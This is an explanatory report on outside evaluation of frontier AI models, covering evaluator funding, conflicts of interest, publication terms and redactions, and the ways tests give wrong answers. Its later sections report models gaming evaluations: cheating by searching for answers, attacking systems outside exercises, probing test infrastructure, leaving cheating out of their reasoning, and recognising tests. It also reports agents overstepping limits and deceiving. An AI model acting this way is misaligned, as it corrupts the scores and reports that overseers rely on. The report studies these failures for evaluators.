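In late 2025 METR said that each of its three main lines of research could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. That total is less than a third of what it costs to train one frontier language model, which Hugging Face puts at $50 million to $100 million. The newest models probably cost more.

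Evaluators also have far fewer staff than the developers they evaluate. METR lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations on its website, while Anthropic and OpenAI each employ thousands. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. If all six are technical staff, they make up about a quarter of METR's researchers and engineers, and METR is also working inside OpenAI.

Evaluators hire from the same small pool as the companies they test. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR is limited mainly by its ability to find excellent researchers and engineers, and that fundraising limits its hiring because pay at AI companies is "skyrocketing". She was asking for donations at the time, but the claim is plausible. People do sometimes leave AI companies to work for evaluators. Tom Cunningham, METR's senior economist, was previously a data scientist at OpenAI.

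More money would help only gradually. An evaluator can buy more model usage within a day, but it can't quickly find someone who knows how to test an agent for deception, would be allowed into a developer's offices, and will accept a nonprofit's salary.

### Who pays

Philanthropy supports many of the best-known nonprofits and university projects. METR says donations fund it. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, and its supporters include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two programmes at Princeton funded HAL. None of these donors sells the models under test, which is a large advantage. But grants end, and donors have their own interests. Donors who worry about AI catastrophes,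 for example, will probably fund tests of rogue agents more readily than tests of medical advice.

Governments also fund evaluators. METR gets a minor part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its supporters. A government doesn't depend on a favorable result the way a developer does, but its priorities can change after an election.

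Developers can also pay evaluators directly, as they do for most red teaming. Fees can grow with the amount of work, which grants rarely do, but the developer decides whether to offer another contract. METR's policy rules out such payments. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. The rule seems to have become stricter, since Barnes earlier wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

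Firms such as Booz Allen and Accenture have other clients, so they could survive losing one developer's business, whereas a nonprofit with a single large grant might not survive losing it. This advantage is weaker when a firm's other work also involves that developer.

Free model usage is the easiest form of support to overlook. METR takes no company money, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers for engineering and research as well as evaluations. It gives no figure, but it was slow to notice the theft of about $600,000 of usage in spring 2026, which suggests the total is large. The stolen usage would have paid for HAL's first round 15 times over. OpenAI also gave HAL free credits for testing OpenAI's models.

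A developer that gives an evaluator free tokens can stop providing them after an unwelcome finding, and the evaluator would then have to pay full price or test less. The developer can't cut the salaries of the evaluator's staff. METR's donors protect it from pressure over salaries, but only partly from pressure over tokens.

Some researchers get a discount without asking for one by using ordinary subscriptions. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how agents adapt as world events unfold, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through coding subscriptions at roughly $220 a month each, and estimates that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. This works only as long as developers keep selling the subscriptions so cheaply.

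### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest sum announced for outside evaluation comes from a developer and a consultancy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

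If both companies spend that much, each will average $200 million a year, more than 13 times what METR hoped to raise for its three lines of research in 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) adds the two sums together in its headline. But the $2 billion doesn't show how much testing Anthropic's models will get, because the companies announced an expectation rather than a binding budget, and "capacity" could include staff and tools that Accenture later uses for other clients.

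Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. In the same announcement, it said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Companies rarely criticise their own arrangements on the day they announce them, and this criticism is fair. But if Anthropic had waited for a better system, it would have had no embedded evaluators in the meantime, or only as many as donors could pay for.

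Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model, according to Anthropic (2025). Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture evaluates a model that it also uses and helps other companies adopt. If it reported that Claude was unsafe, it could lose more money from consulting work than from evaluation fees.

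Accenture has some protection that a small nonprofit lacks. It is a very large company with many other clients, and a scandal over a whitewashed report would damage its reputation with all of them. It is hard to tell from the outside whether that outweighs the commercial pressure, and accounting firms offered much the same reassurance before some of their own scandals.

### What happened when the payer changed in Gujarat

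The best direct evidence that who pays an auditor matters comes from audits of factory pollution. In Gujarat, a state in western India, many industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

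The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned auditors to these plants at random instead of letting the plants pick them, and a central fund paid every auditor the same flat fee. Technicians then returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements without warning the auditor. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these back-checks.

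Under the old system, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit, even though the true emissions were often above it. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from the fear of a back-check. It does show that inspectors can file false reports on a large scale when the companies they inspect pick and pay them, and that changing the inspectors' terms can fix much of this within two years.

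Anthropic chose Accenture as its inspector and pays it, the same kind of arrangement that caused the trouble in Gujarat. But nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results. The likelier problem is that an evaluator who hopes for another contract might choose a narrower question or describe a bad result gently.

Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. A technician with the right instrument could measure a chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit. Most dangerous abilities of AI models have no agreed limit, and two competent teams can get different scores by using different prompts. Random assignment also needs interchangeable auditors, but an expert in biological risk can't replace an expert in deception, and each subject has only a few qualified teams. Finally, the regulator could penalise the plants, whereas an honest report about a voluntary AI test triggers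 no penalty, so there is less reason to expect it to change the developer's behaviour.

Back-checks look like the easiest part to borrow. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the same saved version of the model. It would need the same access and someone to pay for its usage, but rerunning a tenth of the tests should cost much less than a full second evaluation. Paying centrally would require a pooled fund of the kind Anthropic says it would prefer.

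### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

Even an evaluator with an independent source of income may depend on others for equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of power. Design authority means deciding what to test, how to score it and what the results mean. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. The paper applies its framework, PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025.

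In four of the projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. For example, a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound used scans from hospitals in five African countries, but no African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so the hospitals' lack of expensive hardware can't explain this.

In another five projects, African researchers designed the work but did not control the infrastructure. IrokoBench, a test of language models in African languages, relied on computing support from five short-term sources. Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness, used free credits from OpenAI to evaluate OpenAI's models, among others. AfroBench, which tested models in 64 African languages, used credits from two providers. The other two projects ran no models. One criticised a medical benchmark,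 and the other reviewed evidence on AI in higher education.

Only two of the twelve reached what the study calls high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours on powerful chips, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant, to study speech recognition. The SAfriSenti team in South Africa used university hardware and rented cloud machines to test how well models detect sentiment in local languages. Volunteers labelled the data, and the team had no outside funding. Neither team had a large budget, but both could run the models themselves, which nobody outside a developer can do with a closed frontier model.

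The study's central finding is that design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, as Adan and colleagues partly acknowledge, because their definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat a test. Their coding is also debatable. They count a foundation grant as the evaluator's own while it lasts, although the foundation may not renew it. They count Lelapa AI's free Microsoft credits as partial control of infrastructure, but don't do the same for three other projects that relied on credits.

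To check whether poverty alone explained the pattern, the researchers looked at three joint testing exercises run by the international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's role grew from annotating and analysing answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third, which Singapore and the UK led. The reports don't record Kenya running a model in either the second or the third exercise.

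The documents don't record Canada running one either. Canada translated and analysed material in Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did for Kiswahili. National income therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. The arrangement had a practical drawback. In the third exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan staff best placed to spot the Kiswahili errors were using scoring tools that other institutes had built.

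Adan and colleagues plan to study evaluators in rich countries next. METR would be an awkward case for them because it designs its own tests and gets its money from donors, but developers give it free tokens and decide who can see an unreleased model. Even if more donations paid for the tokens, METR would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

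## Conflicts of interest and control over publication

An evaluator that takes no fee from a developer can still have reasons to be lenient. It needs the developer's permission for future access, and its staff may have friends or spouses at the company or may later work there. The developer also often decides how much of the evaluation the public can read.

### Access, jobs and marriages

A developer can benefit from an evaluator's fear of losing access without making any threats. An evaluator who hopes to return next year can choose a milder adjective or leave out a doubtful point. Outsiders can't detect this caution in a published report, so they can't tell how common it is. METR acknowledged the pressure in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, noting that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates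 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The same assessment disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. People also move from AI companies to evaluators. Curi reported in September that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Such a recruit brings valuable knowledge of a company's weak points but may find it hard to write harshly about recent colleagues.

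One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That addresses the concern about the finished investigation, but in any future investigation of OpenAI, the investigator would be examining a company that a spouse helps oversee.

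METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure takes little effort and is better than nothing, but readers still have to guess how much a conflict affected the result. Keeping anyone with a conflict off the work is safer, but difficult for an organisation as small as METR because most experienced people in the field have worked with or for a developer.

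### Evaluators with something to sell

Apollo Research has a commercial monitoring product as well as a team testing models. During its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will assess whether the company's safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers. A finding that detection is weak would show the need for products like Apollo's, but a harsh report may put off potential customers. Because these incentives conflict, the product's existence doesn't show which way Apollo would be biased, if at all, but readers of its reports should still know about the product.

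Goodfire's position is more awkward, since its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. The refusal is decent evidence that Goodfire doesn't simply want to please OpenAI. But Goodfire may get another offer, and its judgement of a possible buyer deserves some extra scepticism.

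### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known conflict in the field came from a contract that kept the funder's name secret. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then, in an acknowledgement added to its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation.

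OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed verbally with Epoch not to use them for training. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

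Epoch promised to tell future contributors more clearly, from the start, about funding and data access. It also began building a holdout set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The holdout set matters more than the apology because a company that secretly trained on the other problems would do noticeably worse on the held-out ones.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 and got a score of about 10%. Epoch offered innocent explanations, including that OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the benchmark, but the suspicion that Epoch's customer had seen the answers made Epoch's honest measurements harder to trust.

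### One ideological network?

Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing safety and benchmarking groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into preventing AI catastrophes. AI companies and safety officials responded that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do.

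The reply explains why the overlap exists, but the overlap remains. If most evaluators believe rogue AI is the main danger, they may all neglect the same other dangers, and adding a fifth organisation from the same circle won't fix that. The two biases alleged in the accusation would also often conflict, since loyalty to Anthropic would make METR play down the risks from Anthropic's models and a strong belief in AI catastrophe would make it exaggerate them.

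METR's record doesn't fit the first bias well. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, based partly on evidence that had appeared later, but judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It also published its original review alongside an updated one, and told readers to rely on the original.

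The second bias is harder to test. METR's November finding that AI is greatly speeding up Anthropic's research is what someone worried about AI would expect. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Researchers are less likely to have bent the evidence towards a result they did not expect.

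SE Gyges objects that METR is no meaningful check on Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A good record can't refute this objection. METR can act as a check only by criticising the company publicly, as a newspaper can. The May review shows that METR is willing to do this, but not that it could continue if Anthropic objected, or could make Anthropic change anything.

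The alternatives have conflicts too. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would make direct competitors the reviewers. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack, who would presumably still need a staff, and its members could have conflicts of their own.

### AEF-1

Evaluators have tried to answer some of these doubts with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets conditions for an outside evaluation's access, independence and transparency. An evaluator can seem respectable while failing any one of these conditions. For example, a team with no ties to a developer learns little if it sees only a finished chatbot. Even with excellent access, its work is no use to the public if the developer writes the conclusions.

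METR's check of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 shows how far an ordinary evaluation can fall short. METR (2026) did the work without pay. Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee, and 10 business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. AEF-1 describes 20 business days as often necessary for a substantially new system. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and then approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed all this at the top of its page, but readers can't tell which words Anthropic changed.

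One obvious weakness of the standard is that evaluators wrote it. They know best what an evaluation needs, but they also benefit from rules that give them more access. An outside body would be more credible in judging when an evaluator is too close to a company.

### Vetoes, redactions and attestations

Publication terms vary widely, even for one evaluator working with one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic block the whole review. METR's November assessment had better terms. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has a separate rule for what employees tell evaluators.

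| | METR's review, October 2026 | METR's assessment, November 2026 | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data and documents, plus about 15 staff interviews | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| Company's power over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information | Can request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
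| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | METR disclosed the veto and that Anthropic made no redactions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Statements by staff | None used | Under the general right to redact | Apollo can publish them only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo establishes the point independently |
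| Result | No redactions, and only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | Apollo plans two reports |

The October review had the harshest terms but no redactions. However, it was a light piece of work based on one document, so Anthropic had less to protect. A veto also distorts the published record, and disclosure cannot correct this because a blocked review would never appear to mention the veto. Readers see only the reviews that companies were willing to have published. Similarly, they would never hear of a company that silently withdrew from METR's May report. METR expects different terms in future.

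A right to redact is more acceptable if the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing and how much it mattered. In May, METR could say that, apart from gaps it pointed out, the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, it had to say that important information had been redacted.

OpenAI's attestation rule can catch errors in what employees tell evaluators informally. An engineer who says that nobody reads a certain alarm, for example, may be wrong or may know about only one team. But asking the company to confirm the remark also gives it advance notice of an embarrassing claim and a chance to decline to confirm it. Apollo will have to treat conversations as leads and look for a document or test result to support each one.

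Employees have their own reasons to be careful about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR. A developer can reasonably insist that staff not decide for themselves which secrets to share, and evaluators would soon lose access if companies thought they were collecting leaks. But such dismissals will probably also make employees who have leaked nothing hesitate to tell an evaluator anything unflattering, even in an approved interview. Written permission to discuss named subjects with named evaluators would protect both the employee and the company better than a general assurance that candour is welcome.

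### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The November assessment is the hardest test so far of whether the public can rely on an evaluator that has seen much more than it can publish. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI. That speedup could compound as each model helps build a better one, until the company advances faster than anyone can check the results.

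METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

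They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

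When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's models have also come close to the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025, though METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

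In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

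METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Readers can question the figure of 1.9, because METR explained how it changes under different assumptions, but they have much less information for evaluating METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, noted that Anthropic had redacted the reasons for that judgement. Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration can continue.

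METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain. This makes trusting METR harder, because two competent readers of the full report might disagree, and nobody outside the two organisations can find out whether they would.

The gaps also limit what others can build on the result. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. A model's overall capability depends on computing power and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,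 labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out first.

Small changes in the starting figure make a large difference to the result of this calculation. The same steps give a labour speed-up of a little over two times with METR's low figure of 1.3, before any allowance for harder discoveries, and 16 to 25 times with its high figure of 3. Anthropic's redactions include its estimates of algorithmic progress, which would replace one of Cotra's main assumptions with a measurement. Her result is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff have informally reported, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

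The exact number has financial and policy consequences. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, the company crosses a threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it.

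METR's access exposed a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was the least alarming accurate description, and the public would not have known this if no outsider had read both versions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the comparison.

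A company can also keep something out of a report by stopping the evaluator from examining it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the change, so readers know that the question is open. The answer would be useful because the division of computing power is harder to fake than a statement that a company takes safety seriously.

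### Should the evidence be public?

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. She argues that the science is in a poor state. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies make claims too vague to verify or disprove. An evaluator who certifies such a claim adds little. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate the important questions and publish what they find, so that other scientists have to trust their honesty but not their judgement.

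She expects three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which they can rarely discuss in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the argument about standards. And the public could tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. This last benefit seems the most important here, because readers who can see the evidence can judge it without settling the accusations about marriages, job offers and ideology, which nobody can settle by examining evaluators' private lives.

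Cotra accepts that evaluators must redact some intellectual property and lack the time to publish everything. She worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, whose report included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can, but she could not say the same of METR's November assessment.

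Anthropic's case for secrecy is strongest where Cotra's first benefit is largest. Everybody is safer if developers can learn from each other's monitoring systems, but if they can learn how Anthropic doubled its pace of research, Anthropic loses its lead and the whole industry may speed up, which is the outcome that people worried about AI most want to avoid. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the methods, but a less convincing one for withholding every measurement of how well they work. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was of each kind. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, so somebody outside the company should test it.

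On 18 November 2026, the British House of Commons published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth*. *Guardrails for growth* listed independent verification of safety claims and the lack of legal powers over model access among the gaps in regulation. Nine days later, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic to ask for METR's full report.

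Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, told Byrne that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the report or the missing information. White described the material as highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

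Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case against publication but said it did not rule out showing the report privately to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has called for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

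Byrne's second request, for a confidential copy, is much harder to refuse than the first. Anthropic's stated objection is that competitors would benefit, but they would see a confidential copy only if somebody leaked it. Eleven MPs and their staff might do so, though a reading room that banned copying and phones would reduce the risk. The committee would also need technical help, because the evidence confused even the people who produced it. If Anthropic won't trust politicians with the document, it could let a second evaluator read the full version and publish a statement on whether METR's conclusions follow from it. Only a few more people would then see the secrets, and the public would no longer have to rely on one organisation's word.

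## How outside evaluations give wrong or weak answers

An evaluator can publish a report in full and still reach a wrong conclusion, because the test itself may be faulty. Some faults make a model look weaker than it is, while others make it look more capable or better behaved.

### Weak elicitation

A model's score depends partly on how hard the tester tried. A tester gives an agent some tools, reads the transcripts of its failures, and perhaps finds that it ran out of tokens or submitted its answers in the wrong format. She then fixes the setup and tries again. If she has only a few days, she may get through just one round, and then she reports flaws in her setup as weaknesses of the model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats prompt formats, model settings and the surrounding software as part of what a test measures.

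Time pressure also reduces the number of runs. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* describes a hypothetical test in which infrastructure problems spoil three of ten planned trials. Everyone else at the company is ready to launch, so the staff report results over five trials instead of rerunning them all. An outside team whose access ends on Friday faces the same temptation. If a model fails all five trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, compared with 26% if it fails all ten.

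In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance for outside evaluators that includes elicitation experiments in test design, before the main run. Even when the testing window is fixed, a team can prepare its tools on older models and keep the window for the new one. The team can also report whether the score was still rising when access ended. If it was, readers should treat the result as a minimum.

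### Tests that are too easy

In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. An upper bound requires tasks that the model fails, since solving a task shows only that the model can do at least that much. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested before had solved. METR could not set an upper bound with these tasks and said it would need to develop more hard tasks.

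METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend from earlier models, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and some weaknesses it had seen. For example, the model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. The judgement is sensible, but an argument from a trend is least reliable when a model jumps ahead of that trend, which is what a tester most needs to catch.

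Harder tests help for a while. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR reports that agents can already complete tasks that would take people weeks. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR supplemented benchmarks with open-ended challenges and information from companies, and considered what nobody had reported seeing agents do. This evidence doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, but other teams can't easily repeat it or compare it between models.

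### Models that cheat

An agent cheats on a test when it exploits a bug in the test or breaks the rules instead of solving the task. Every way of handling a cheated attempt has a drawback. METR normally counts it as a failure, which produced its lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40), but the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheated attempts as successes put the estimate far outside the range the tasks can measure.

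METR also tried discarding the cheated attempts, which left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Other testers have found the problem in many models. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking exercises in which the model must find a hidden string of characters without leaving the assigned target. Every model tested cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise, and probed the testing software for the answer.

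The two easiest ways to catch cheating did not work well. When the institute asked models about their conduct, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their chains of thought, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The institute used an AI monitor to scan whole transcripts and checked its accuracy against examples that people had identified. Because the monitor misses some cases, the published rates are minimums. For the capability results it publishes, the institute's staff also read transcripts by hand, which slows the work.

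Cheating can greatly inflate a score if nobody checks for it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security firm Dreadnode and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of attempts on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Individual scores were up to five times too high. Cheating occurred in 37.1% of successful attempts, compared with 3.4% in an earlier audit, though the models and conditions differed.

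The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned the models that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still passed some tests by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, which may be harder for an evaluator to spot.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants hacks in its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on human readers or AI judges, both of which make mistakes. But an agent may find a loophole that nobody planted, so the evaluator still has to read a sample of transcripts. Until detection improves, publishing the score with and without cheating, as METR and Kouremetis did, is probably the most useful practice.

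### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make a dangerous model look safe, but models don't always guess a test's purpose correctly. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it tried to work out what the test was for. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that misidentifies the test will probably fake the wrong behaviour. But the model is still responding to what it thinks is a test, so the result is weak evidence of how it would treat a customer.

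Besides examining a model's activations, evaluators can look at evidence from ordinary use. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR collected incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests, and rated how far each agent had overstepped its limits and how deceptive it had been. It put little weight on benchmarks of a model's tendencies or on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Real work gives an agent fewer cues that it is being tested, but this method depends on companies noticing incidents and reporting them.

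### Leaked and reused questions

A test measures memory or search skills if the model has seen the answers or can look them up. Testers at NIST, a US government agency, found agents solving tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, with answers or walkthroughs from the internet. NIST attributes three such cases to GPT-5 and one to o3. Agents can also look up answers to SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether they can fix real bugs in public software. The software's maintainers have already fixed those bugs, and the newer code is public.

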